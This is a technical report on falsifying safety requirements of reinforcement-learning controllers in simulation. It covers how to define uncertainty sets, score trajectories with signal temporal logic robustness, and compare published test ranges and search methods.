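# Falsifying safety properties of reinforcement learning controllers under environmental uncertainty

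## What it means to falsify a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. For example, it might read a car's speed and set the throttle. Engineers long derived controllers by hand from the physics of the machine, but many now train them by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts the function that maps its observations to actions until the total reward stops rising. That function is the controller, also called the policy. In falsification, a tester searches a simulator for conditions under which the trained controller breaks a stated safety requirement. A successful search produces a run in which the controller does so.

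Such a search is needed because of how controllers are trained. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues point out that training continues by trial and error until performance appears to settle, which does not guarantee the desired behavior in every case. Training raises the expected reward, which is an average over many runs, and this average can be close to its maximum even when a few runs end badly.

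### A high score with failures inside it

For example, in one small standard task, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track. At every step the controller receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. According to the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a software library that supplies such tasks, each step earns one point. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed, so a perfect score is 500.

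The cart-pole reward is unusually close to a safety requirement because points stop exactly when the pole falls, but the average score still hides failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) took six cart-pole controllers with near-maximal average scores and tried to prove that each keeps the pole up for 200 steps from every permitted start. The proof failed for all six. They then simulated one of the controllers from 100 million random starts and found 12 that led to a fall before step 200. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including even one such start, and all the falls together lower the average score by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Removing these falls would therefore barely improve the average that training maximizes, and training encounters them only by chance.

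Larger systems behave the same way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. A tester who drew starting poses at random would therefore need, on average, more than a third as many episodes as training took to see one fall.

### The closed loop and the formal problem

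The controller only pushes the cart, and the physics determines how the cart and pole respond, so the test must cover the loop that connects them. At each step, the controller receives an observation of the simulator's current state and returns an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the physics. The sequence of states and actions from one run is a trajectory. Elimelech and colleagues note that researchers have put much effort into checking neural networks in isolation, and they find this inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole system. For example, one wrong push may do no harm if the next push corrects it, while a series of individually sensible pushes can carry the cart off the track.

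The tester acts on the loop from outside, in two ways. Some numbers, such as the starting position or the mass of the pole, stay fixed for a run, and these are the environment parameters. Other influences, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind, change from step to step, and these are disturbances. The uncertainty set, written W, contains every combination that the test allows. In the cart-pole test of Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a member w of W consists of four starting values:

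- cart position between −0.9 and 0.9
- cart velocity between −0.3 and 0.3
- pole angle within 3 degrees of upright
- angular velocity within 2 degrees per second

The specification is the safety requirement written in a form that a program can check a trajectory against. Here it requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees and the cart within 2.4 units for 500 steps. Each trajectory gets a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. For the angle limit alone, a run with a maximum tilt of 9 degrees would score 3, and a run with a maximum tilt of 13 degrees would score −1.

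Write ξ(w) for the trajectory that starts from w, and ρ for the robustness value. The falsification problem is then:

find w ∈ W such that ρ(ξ(w)) < 0.

Any such w is a counterexample. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) search for one by minimizing the robustness value over w and checking whether it falls below zero. The signed value guides the search because it distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one. The cart-pole reward cannot make this distinction, as Lin and colleagues observe, because every passing run earns exactly 500.

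Testers cannot write ρ(ξ(w)) as a formula and solve it, so they have to run a simulation to get each value, and a detailed simulator can be slow. They therefore work with a limited amount of simulation, and Elimelech and colleagues measure a method's success by the total length of simulation before the first counterexample.

The definition also assumes that w determines the whole trajectory. In a simulator with random elements, the controller may pass under w once and fail under the same w the next time. Lin and colleagues avoid this by running every test with one fixed random seed, whereas Uesato and colleagues keep the randomness and assign each starting condition a probability of failure.

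A counterexample is always relative to the set W. The standard cart-pole task starts all four state variables within 0.05 of zero. König and colleagues kept that range, while Lin and colleagues let the cart start up to eighteen times as far from the center. If W is wide enough, every controller fails, because no action can save the pole from some starts. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues published other controllers that succeed from the failing starts, which shows that the failures are due to the controller under test.

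### Does a failure exist, how likely is it, can it be ruled out?

"Testing for safety" can mean any of three tasks, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

- **Falsification:** does W contain a counterexample at all?
- **Estimation:** if the conditions follow a stated probability distribution p, what is the failure probability, Pr[ρ(ξ(w)) < 0] with w drawn from p?
- **Verification:** does the specification hold for every w in W?

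For the controller that fell in 12 of 100 million starts, falsification can succeed because a counterexample exists, estimation gives a failure probability of roughly one in eight million under uniformly random starts, and verification is impossible because the property is false. Changing the distribution, say by making extreme starts more common, would change the estimate but not the other two answers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) adds a task between falsification and estimation, which is to find the most probable failure.

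A good falsification search concentrates its tests on the worst conditions in W, so its failure rate overstates the true failure probability. If 50 of 200 runs fail, the true probability may be thousands of times smaller than 25 percent. Uesato and colleagues, who did both falsification and estimation, had to reweight each result to correct for how much more often their method chose that condition than it would occur naturally. Plain random sampling avoids this correction, but they calculate that it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. For a car maker that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, that means at least 100 million miles of driving.

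The claim under test is that the bad event does not happen for any w in W. A single trajectory in which it does happen falsifies the claim, and anyone with the simulator can replay that trajectory. Passed tests cannot verify the claim, because W usually contains infinitely many points and the tests cover only finitely many.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is effective at finding bugs but does not guarantee correctness when it finds none. This limitation showed up in an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, who trained a controller for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target and let six numbers vary, including the target's position. In three of ten repetitions, 200 random tests found no counterexample, while their guided search found counterexamples in all ten with the same number of runs.

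A single run can refute a safety property such as "the pole never falls". As Corso and colleagues explain, it cannot refute a property such as "the car eventually reaches the hilltop", because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes the second property refutable. If the car must arrive within 200 steps, a run in which it has not arrived by then is a counterexample. To count as a counterexample, the failure must also occur in the system that the claim is about. A tester who searched a simplified stand-in has to repeat the run on the original system, and a failure in a simulator refutes a claim about the physical machine only to the extent that the simulator matches the machine.

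### What the tester needs to know

Falsification is usually black-box testing. The tester must be able to start the simulator from a chosen w and read enough of the trajectory to evaluate the specification, but doesn't need to know the equations of motion, the network's weights or the training method. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) requires only the ability to run experiments on the system, either in simulation or on the physical device. Corso and colleagues apply the term "black box" to any system too complex to reason about explicitly, so a large neural network qualifies even when all its weights are known.

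Black-box methods differ in how much information they use. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, random testing uses only the ranges in W. Their own method adds a human judgment about where the task is hardest, which for the cart-pole is the corners of W. Two rival tools, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, use the states and rewards from each run.

Using more information did not reliably help find failures faster. On the cart-pole, where the controller failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, random testing needed about 490 tests on average to find the first failure. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed more than 2,000, while the method that used human judgment needed 63. Reward is useful for guiding the search when it changes on the way to failure. On a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, reward varies between passing runs, unlike on the cart-pole, and MDPFuzz needed 96 tests compared with about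 2,200 for random testing.

White-box methods use the system's inner workings. König and colleagues begin with all permitted starting states and compute, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could reach. If that region contains no unsafe state, they have a proof of safety, which black-box testing cannot provide. However, the dynamics must be known, the proof covers a limited number of steps, and the computation can run out of memory. Their controllers were small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the state. On the valley task, which has two state variables, alternating proof and retraining produced a full 200-step proof in 53 of 60 attempts. On the cart-pole task, which has four, no attempt reached 200 steps, and the average proof covered about 93.

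Their calculation can also raise false alarms. The computed region is slightly larger than the true one, so an "unsafe" verdict may concern states that the cart never visits. The team therefore looked for concrete falls. White-box analysis can report failures that do not exist, while black-box search can miss real ones.

### From engineered to learned controllers

The method is older than its use on learned controllers. Around 2009 and 2010, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and separately Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, developed ways to score a signal against a formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time such as "the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". Two toolboxes for automated testing followed, Breach in 2010 and S-TaLiRo in 2011. They were used to test engineered control systems, typically models of an automatic transmission or an engine's fuel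 supply.

Around 2018, researchers applied the same methods to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The methods needed little change because a black-box search does not depend on how the controller was built. Ghosh and colleagues tested the reaching arm and the car in the valley. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated driving and the humanoid. For the humanoid, they learned from the falls of earlier, weaker versions, which cut the typical search from 110,000 episodes to 33.

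The older line of work now includes learned controllers too. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition of falsification tools, with reports going back to 2017. Eight tools took part in 2026. The benchmarks still include the transmission and the fuel supply, and now also include neural-network controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. One of the tools uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure probability estimation and formal proof within one framework.

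### The steps of a test campaign

Corso and colleagues list four steps: define the property, define a number to guide the search, choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a counterexample or has covered the space well enough. A campaign on a learned controller needs some work before and after these. In order:

1. Decide which environment parameters and disturbances may vary, and how far. This fixes W.
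2. Write the specification, including the length of the run.
3. Turn the specification into a robustness value, so that the search can tell a near miss from an easy pass.
4. Choose a search method and a simulation budget.
5. Run the search until it finds a counterexample or spends the budget.
6. Replay every counterexample on the original simulator and, where possible, on the physical system. The ARCH-COMP organizers do a version of this when they recheck the failing inputs that competitors submit.
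7. Retrain or redesign the controller and test it again from the beginning. Retraining produces a different function, and the passes of the old one do not carry over.
8. If the search found nothing, report that together with W, the specification, the method and the budget. A claim about how rare failures are needs an estimate under a stated distribution, and a claim that there are none needs a certificate, which is a statement that the specification holds over all of W under listed assumptions.

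## Deciding what is uncertain and how far it may vary

To define W, a tester chooses which numbers in the simulator may vary, how to represent them, and what limits to set on them. Finding no failures means little if W is too narrow, while too wide a W makes the search return failures that no controller could have prevented.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A common starting point is the set of conditions under which the controller was trained. Ghosh and colleagues let parameters vary around their training values because a simulator's parameters are only estimates of the true ones. They argue that this ensures a counterexample can occur in the real system. That holds only if the ranges match the actual error in the estimates, which could not be measured because their benchmark tasks had no physical machine.

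Both the task and the starting state can be uncertain. A robot arm may have to reach for a target in a new place each time, and a cart may start off-center or already rolling. Engineers also rarely know physical parameters such as mass, friction, gravity and engine power exactly, and some of these change in service, for example when a vehicle takes on a load. Motors may also respond more or less strongly than the simulator assumes. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) imitates this in a simulated race car by multiplying its steering and speed commands by adjustable factors.

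Sensor noise, by contrast, changes only what the controller observes, not the physics. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, therefore use separate inputs for disturbances to the machine (w) and measurement noise (v). In this report, w covers both. A false reading can cause harm only through the controller's response, and one changed action may not violate the specification, so a test of sensor noise must also cover the whole control loop.

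A test can model other agents in more than one way. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), Chou, Sahin and colleagues test cruise control behind another car and treat that car's acceleration as a disturbance, so the tester can choose every move the lead driver makes. Zhang and colleagues instead fix the lead car's lowest and highest acceleration before the run. These limits determine how gently or abruptly the car may drive but leave its individual moves open.

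### Four ways to write the set down

The simplest model is a box. Each parameter gets a lower and an upper limit:

W = [a₁, b₁] × [a₂, b₂] × … × [aₙ, bₙ]

Almost every search method accepts a box, and Elimelech and colleagues point out that most optimization methods require one, with the number of parameters fixed in advance. They add that these methods do not directly handle discrete choices, such as the type of road surface. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine earlier test cases, can handle these choices. A box's main weakness is that it cannot represent relationships between parameters. Even if long poles are always heavy, the box still includes long, light ones. It also includes all its corners, where every parameter is at an extreme, and six parameters give 64 corners.

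A second model is a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. This suits gusts, pushes and sensor noise. It also lets the tester build a failing run piece by piece, by running the simulator for a few steps, looking at the result, and then choosing the next disturbance. Elimelech and colleagues note that this kind of search suits requirements that a run can break at a definite moment, but not requirements such as "reach the goal", which every run fails until it gets there.

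A tester can also flatten the sequence into a box with one dimension per step. Ghosh and colleagues do this for a car that must brake before an obstacle. The obstacle is at position 5, and the sensor may report anything between 4.5 and 5.5 at each of 100 steps, so W has 100 dimensions. W includes some strange sensors, such as one whose reading jumps from one end of the range to the other at every step. Random sampling also works poorly here, because if each reading is an independent uniform draw, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Random draws will therefore practically never produce a sensor that reads 0.2 too far throughout the run, which is quite an ordinary fault. A tester would often do better to describe the noise with two or three numbers, such as a constant offset and a jitter size.

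When the controller uses a camera or a laser scanner, the tester can't freely choose a sequence of readings and keep them consistent with one another. Each reading depends on where the car is, which depends on the controller's earlier actions.

A probability distribution over W is a third option. It describes how often each condition occurs, and it can express the link between length and weight that a box misses. Computing a failure probability or finding the most probable failure requires a distribution. Distributions also suit methods that repeatedly draw conditions, keep the worst, and shift the distribution toward them. But Elimelech and colleagues observe that the knowledge needed to specify a distribution is often unavailable. Unbounded distributions also cause a problem for falsification. A normal distribution, for example, gives even absurd conditions some probability, so a counterexample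 almost always exists. The tester therefore has to truncate the distribution, for instance to the region that holds 99.9 percent of the probability.

The fourth model, which Elimelech and colleagues propose, is a scene. It consists of the system's starting state and a description of its surroundings. The surroundings have two parts: parameters that affect the whole run, and any number of elements that the system may notice only from nearby. In their example, a car drives along a track with obstacles. The track's curve, length and width are parameters, and each obstacle is an element with a position and a radius:

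{(x₁, y₁, r₁), (x₂, y₂, r₂), …}

The simulator then produces the laser scans as the car drives, which solves the problem of inconsistent images. A scene can include discrete and symbolic choices, and the number of obstacles can vary. A varying number is awkward for searches that need a fixed-length list of numbers, but a tester can restore a box-shaped search space by fixing the number at, say, five. A search can also add, remove or replace one obstacle at a time.

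Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, note that most reinforcement learning simulators offer no setting for starting conditions. Their open-source tool attaches the tester's code to two functions that nearly all of these simulators share, reset and step. Code attached to reset sets environment parameters before a run, and code attached to step applies disturbances or corrupts observations during it.

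### Published ranges

Most published tests use boxes. The table gives the ranges for several of them, in each simulator's own units unless otherwise noted. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) builds on the work of Ghosh and colleagues, so the two groups' mountain-car boxes are nearly the same.

| System | Source | What varies, and how far |
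|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Ghosh and colleagues | goal ±0.2 in x and y; position perturbation ±0.1 in x and y; velocity perturbation ±0.005 in x and y |
| Mountain car | Ghosh and colleagues | start −0.6 to −0.4; starting velocity ±0.025; goal 0.4 to 0.6; maximum speed 0.55 to 0.75; engine power 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
| Mountain car | Shahrooei and colleagues | start −0.6 to −0.4; starting velocity ±0.003; goal 0.4 to 0.6; maximum speed 0.055 to 0.075; engine power 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
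| Braking car | Ghosh and colleagues | 100 sensor readings, each 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Cart-pole | Shahrooei and colleagues | position ±2; velocity ±0.05; angle ±0.2 radians; angular velocity ±0.05; pole mass 0.05 to 0.15; pole length 0.4 to 0.6; pushing force 0 to 10 |
| Cart-pole | Lin and colleagues | position ±0.9; velocity ±0.3; angle ±3 degrees; angular velocity ±2 degrees per second |
| Lunar lander | Gross and colleagues | starting force ±1000 on each of two axes, over fixed terrain |
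| Cruise control | Chou and colleagues | both cars' starting speeds 0 to 25 m/s; starting gap 4 to 200 m; lead car's acceleration −0.97 to 0.65 m/s² |

The maximum speeds in the two mountain-car rows differ by a factor of ten, and the larger figures are almost certainly a misprint. The standard task caps the speed at 0.07 per step, which is inside the range of Shahrooei and colleagues and far below that of Ghosh and colleagues. The strongest engine setting adds at most 0.0025 to the car's speed per step, so the car would need about 60 units of level track to reach 0.55, and the whole track is less than 2 units long. If the experiments did use 0.55 to 0.75, the car never reached the cap, and only four of the five search parameters mattered.

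Saying that a controller passed on cart-pole means little without the ranges. Lin and colleagues allow six times as much starting velocity as Shahrooei and colleagues, but Shahrooei and colleagues allow more than twice the displacement and nearly four times the tilt. Neither of the two cart-pole boxes contains the other, so a controller could pass in one and fail in the other.

### When the ranges decide the result

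A box can also conflict with the specification. Shahrooei and colleagues require the cart to stay within 1 unit of the center and the pole within 9 degrees of upright, but their box includes position perturbations of up to 2 units and angle perturbations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees). The box would fit the standard task's looser limits of 2.4 units and 12 degrees.

They do not state when the perturbations apply. The most natural reading is that the perturbations shift the starting state, since one choice of the seven numbers determines the whole trajectory. On that reading, with uniform draws, half of the starts break the position limit and about a fifth break the angle limit, so about 61 percent of runs fail before the controller acts. The published results do not settle whether this reading is right. They report collecting 20 counterexamples in about 20 runs, which is consistent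 with most starts being unsafe. However, the worst robustness values they report average only about −0.10, while a start at position 2 would exceed the position limit by a full unit. They may have rescaled the margins, or the position perturbation may work in some other way.

A tester can avoid the ambiguity by evaluating the specification on the starting state alone and removing every w that already fails. This check takes almost no compute because it needs no simulation.

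The force range raises a problem that this check would miss. In the standard task the cart gets a push of 10, so the range of 0 to 10 only ever weakens the controller. At zero, the controller has no influence at all. Slightly above zero, it still has too little. Take a pole at rest at an angle θ from upright, on a cart of mass 1 with a pole of mass 0.1, the standard values. The push stops the pole from falling further only if

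force ≥ (1 + 0.1) × 9.8 × tan θ.

At 5 degrees this is about 0.94, so with any weaker push the pole falls whatever the controller does, even though the starting state satisfies the specification at time zero.

### Failures that no controller could avoid

Driving has the same problem. Chou and colleagues observe that "do not crash" is trivial to falsify, because a slow car can cut in so close that no braking will help. Their specification for cruise control requires a gap of at least 4 meters and at least 1.7 seconds of travel, and limits braking to about 3 m/s² for comfort. Even a gap that meets these rules may be too short. A car traveling at 25 m/s, 45 meters behind a stationary one, meets both gap rules at that moment but needs about 100 meters to stop at the braking limit.

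Their proposal is to restrict tests to starts that some controller can survive. They compute a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states with the following property: from each state in it, some action keeps the system inside the set whatever the disturbance does. Yang and Ozay describe the same calculation from the other side, as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It begins with the unsafe states, D₀, and repeatedly adds the states from which the surroundings can force a loss:

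Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {x : for every action u there is a disturbance w such that f(x, u, w) ∈ Dₖ}

Here f(x, u, w) is the next state. Once the set stops growing, it contains every starting state from which no controller can guarantee safety. Any failure that begins outside the final set is therefore avoidable, at least for a controller that knows the exact state. Computing the set requires a model of the machine but no knowledge of the controller under test.

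Chou and colleagues then measured how many ordinary counterexamples pass this filter. They ran S-TaLiRo, one of the older falsification toolboxes, 100 times on each of several cruise controllers, allowing only starts that met the gap rules at time zero. Against Comma AI's open-source driving software, S-TaLiRo found a failure in 68 percent of the runs, and in 51 percent it found one that started inside the invariant set. So for a quarter of the failures, there was no evidence that any controller could have avoided them. For six simpler hand-designed controllers, that share was only 4 to 6 percent. This difference is expected, since improving a controller removes avoidable failures and leaves the unavoidable ones. I expect the filter to matter most for well-trained controllers, though none of the controllers in this experiment came from reinforcement learning.

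Only some of the hardest survivable starts lay on the edge of the invariant set, where the team had expected to find them. When the lead car braked as hard as the test allowed, one of the hand-designed controllers broke the 1.7-second rule from 42 percent of edge starts and from 58 percent of starts further inside. With more room ahead, the car accelerated to its target speed and was driving fast when it met the slow car. Sampling only the edge would miss many failures of this kind.

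The filter has practical limits. Chou and colleagues computed the set only for a simplified car model and only for safety requirements. Their set is also smaller than the largest possible one, so a start outside it may still be survivable. Yang and Ozay report that one version of their method works for up to four state variables and another for ten or more, both for machines with fairly simple equations. Where no such model exists, a tester can try other controllers from the same start, as Lin and colleagues did. If none succeeds, it remains unknown whether the start is survivable.

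Sensor noise can make a failure unavoidable even if a controller with access to the true state could avoid it. Yang and Ozay give an example with two states that can produce the same reading. One state is safe only if the controller chooses "blue", the other only if it chooses "red". Any controller that starts with only the reading must fail from one of them. Retraining can only change which state it fails from, so preventing both failures requires a better sensor or, if the run began before reaching these states, a controller that uses the run's history.

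### Tolerance: how far until something breaks?

In the methods described so far, the tester picks the ranges and then looks for failures. Zhang and colleagues instead ask how small a change in the parameters is enough to break the specification. They write δ₀ for the nominal parameters, which are the values the designers expect, and δ for changed ones. A controller tolerates δ if every trajectory under δ has a robustness value of at least zero. Its tolerance is the largest set of parameters it tolerates.

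Nobody can compute that set for a black-box controller, so they look for the nearest point outside it:

minimize ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0,

where Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness value of any trajectory under δ. Their reason for preferring small deviations is that they are likelier in practice, and a designer should fix them first.

The obvious method, using an existing tool to minimize the sum of the distance and the robustness value, tends to find the wrong points. Suppose one deviation lies at distance 0.1 and barely fails, with a robustness value of −0.01, and another lies at distance 0.3 and fails badly, with −0.4. The sums are 0.09 and −0.1, so the search selects the more distant one.

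Zhang and colleagues instead nest two searches. The outer search proposes a deviation, and the inner search looks for the worst trajectory under that deviation, for example by varying the starting state. The outer search uses the result to choose its next proposals. Both use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples candidates and adjusts its sampling distribution toward the better ones. In a further variant, the outer search also compares the worst trajectory under the deviation with the worst one under nominal conditions, and favors deviations that make the two differ. The idea is that a controller overfits to its training conditions, so unfamiliar behavior is a hint that failure is near even when the robustness value has hardly changed.

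The experiments covered six simulated systems, with three runs per method and 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the smallest normalized distance at which each method found a failure. The list of deviating parameters comes from the extended version of the same paper (2024).

| System | What deviates | Single search on the sum | Nested search | Nested, with trajectory comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
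| Cart-pole | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, push | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | force, speed response, steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between walls | speed response, steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | vehicle mass, lead car's lowest and highest acceleration | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
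| Water tank | inflow rate, outflow rate | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The nested search did better wherever a comparison was possible, although the difference was negligible for the water tank. The trajectory comparison helped on four systems and hurt on two. There were only three runs each, so I wouldn't conclude much from the smaller gaps.

These distances are upper bounds, because the inner search may miss a failing trajectory at a smaller deviation. The lander's distance of 0.02 is so small that a tester should first confirm, with an equally thorough inner search, that the controller passes under nominal conditions.

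The distance measure treats a step in gravity like an equal normalized step in wind. Unless the normalization reflects how much each quantity varies in practice, the measure does not support the claim that smaller deviations are more likely. For example, a robot's payload may easily be off by half, while the length of its arm is rarely off by even one percent. A tester who uses tolerance therefore still has to measure how much each quantity varies.

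### Setting the ranges and recording them

None of the boxes in the table of published ranges has measurements to justify its limits. That is understandable for benchmark tasks, but the following procedure would be better for a real machine.

1. List every number that the simulator holds fixed. Gross and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 read a simulator's source code and extract parameters such as gravity, cart mass and pole length. Whatever the tester decides not to vary becomes an assumption of the test and belongs in the record with its value.
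2. Measure the rest, repeatedly and under working conditions. The lowest and highest of n measurements make a first range, but a narrow one: if the measurements are independent and conditions stay the same, the next one falls outside with probability 2/(n + 1). That is about 10 percent after 20 measurements and 2 percent after 99. Add a margin for this and for the error of the instrument.
3. Keep measurements of related quantities together, so that a link such as the one between length and weight stays visible. For sensors, record whole stretches of time, because a slow drift and a rapid jitter can have the same limits.
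4. Choose the model that fits. Quantities that stay constant during a run go into a box, changing ones into a sequence or a few noise parameters, and a varying number of objects into a scene. Use a distribution if there is enough data to support one.
5. Compare the ranges with the simulator's defaults. A nominal value outside its range, or right at the end of it, usually means a slip in the units or a misplaced decimal point.
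6. Remove starts that already break the specification. Mark those that no controller is known to survive, and report failures from them separately.
7. Repeat the search in smaller and larger copies of the box, say at half and one and a half times the width. The size at which failures first appear is a rough measure of tolerance, and it tells a reader how much the verdict depends on the limits.

The record should give each parameter's name, unit, nominal value and limits, where the limits came from, and whether the value applies at the start or at every step. A typical entry might read: "pole mass, kg, nominal 0.100, range 0.095 to 0.105, from 30 weighings plus scale error, fixed for each run". The record should also include the simulator's version and random seed, and the exact w of every run, including the runs that passed.

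## Turning the safety requirement into a number

With W fixed, each w gives a trajectory, and the search needs one signed number for each trajectory. To get that number, testers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), the form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed, and then use fixed rules to compute a robustness value from the formula and the trajectory. The arithmetic is easy, but translating an English sentence into the right formula is harder, and no search can correct a wrong formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread a closely related notation, points out that a tool will blindly apply whatever property its user wrote.

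### Always, eventually and until

An STL formula starts from comparisons such as "speed ≤ 120". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine them, and three operators add time limits, counted from the current moment t:

- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more of those moments.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ comes true at some moment in that window, and φ holds from t up to then.

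"If φ then ψ" needs no operator of its own, because it means the same as "(not φ) or ψ".

The value of a comparison is its margin, so "speed ≤ 120" has the value 120 − speed. Larger formulas get their values from their parts. With ρ(φ, t) for the value of φ at time t, the rules are:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
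| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

The value of an "and" is the minimum over its parts because the whole formula fails if any part fails. "Always" is an "and" over many moments, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. A trajectory's value is the value of the formula at time 0.

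Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, evaluate the requirement "always[0,20] speed ≤ 120" for a simulated car. In one run, the speed peaks at about 119.6 during the first 20 seconds, which gives the requirement a value of 0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but this doesn't count because it happens outside the 20-second window. In another run, the speed reaches 120.2 at second 20, and the value is −0.21.

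How to interpret a value of exactly zero is a matter of convention, because "speed ≤ 120" and "speed < 120" have the same margin, but only the first is satisfied at a speed of 120. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, treat zero as inconclusive, while Ghosh and colleagues count it as a violation.

Tools are most likely to disagree about "until". Koll and colleagues use a signal x that is 3 at time 0, 11 at time 5, −2 at time 7 and −3 at time 10. The formula is "x ≥ 0 until[4,9] x < 10", so only the readings at times 5 and 7 are in the window. At time 5, x is above 10 by 1, so the score is −1. At time 7, the margin for "x < 10" is 12 and the lowest earlier margin for "x ≥ 0" is 3, so the score is the smaller of these, 3. The trajectory's score is the larger of −1 and 3. Since 3 is positive, the trajectory passes.

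However, x is already below zero at time 7. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a rule that requires "x ≥ 0" to hold at that moment too, so the same trajectory has the value −1 and fails. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* gives a third version, which starts checking φ only when the window opens. This version contradicts the paper's true-or-false definition and is probably a misprint. A tester who needs "until" should run a four-reading example like this one through the tool before trusting it.

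### The quadcopter rule and its units

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must fly below 3 m whenever its battery is below 30 percent. Rewritten with "or", the rule is "battery ≥ 0.3 or height < 3", so its value at each moment is

max(battery − 0.3, 3 − height).

At battery 0.2 and height 3.5 this is max(−0.1, −0.5) = −0.1, a violation. For a whole flight, "always" takes the lowest such value.

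The −0.1 comes entirely from the battery, and it would be the same if the quadcopter were at 30 m. If the tester records the battery in percent, the value at the same moment is max(−10, −0.5) = −0.5. The sign is unchanged, but the value now comes entirely from the height.

The difference in scale between battery and height does the most harm before a failure, when the search relies on the value to guide it towards one. Suppose the battery is at 90 percent and the height is 1 m. With the battery as a fraction, the value is max(0.6, 2) = 2, and draining the battery changes nothing until the quadcopter has climbed above 2.4 m. With the battery in percent, the value is max(60, 2) = 60, and climbing changes nothing until the battery has dropped below 32 percent. A failure needs both a low battery and a high altitude, but at any one time the value reflects progress on only one of them.

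In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem. Their example is a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin runs into the thousands and the speed margin into the tens, and measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the mismatch sixty times worse. The problem is common because most industrial requirements have this "if trigger, then countermeasure" form. They note that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve it.

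The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the range that its own quantity can cover. Doing this before combining the parts never changes the verdict, because dividing by a positive number keeps each margin's sign, and the sign of the result under minimum, maximum and "not" depends only on those signs. Using one common range for all the margins is a mistake, because it can make a large margin look like a near miss. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which the engine's range sets the scale, so a run with a margin of 45 gets the value 45/2100, or about 0.02, although the car's speed is nowhere near its limit. The paper instead works out a range from the parts of the formula.

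Another option is to squash every margin to between −1 and 1 with tanh, as *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) does. For a signal that stays between −3 and 3, "x ≥ 10" and "x ≥ 10,000,000" are equally false, and squashing makes their values nearly equal. But tanh is almost flat beyond about 3, so margins of 5 and 50 also become nearly equal, and a search that starts far from failure has little information about which changes bring it closer. Dividing each margin by a sensible range before applying tanh avoids most of this problem.

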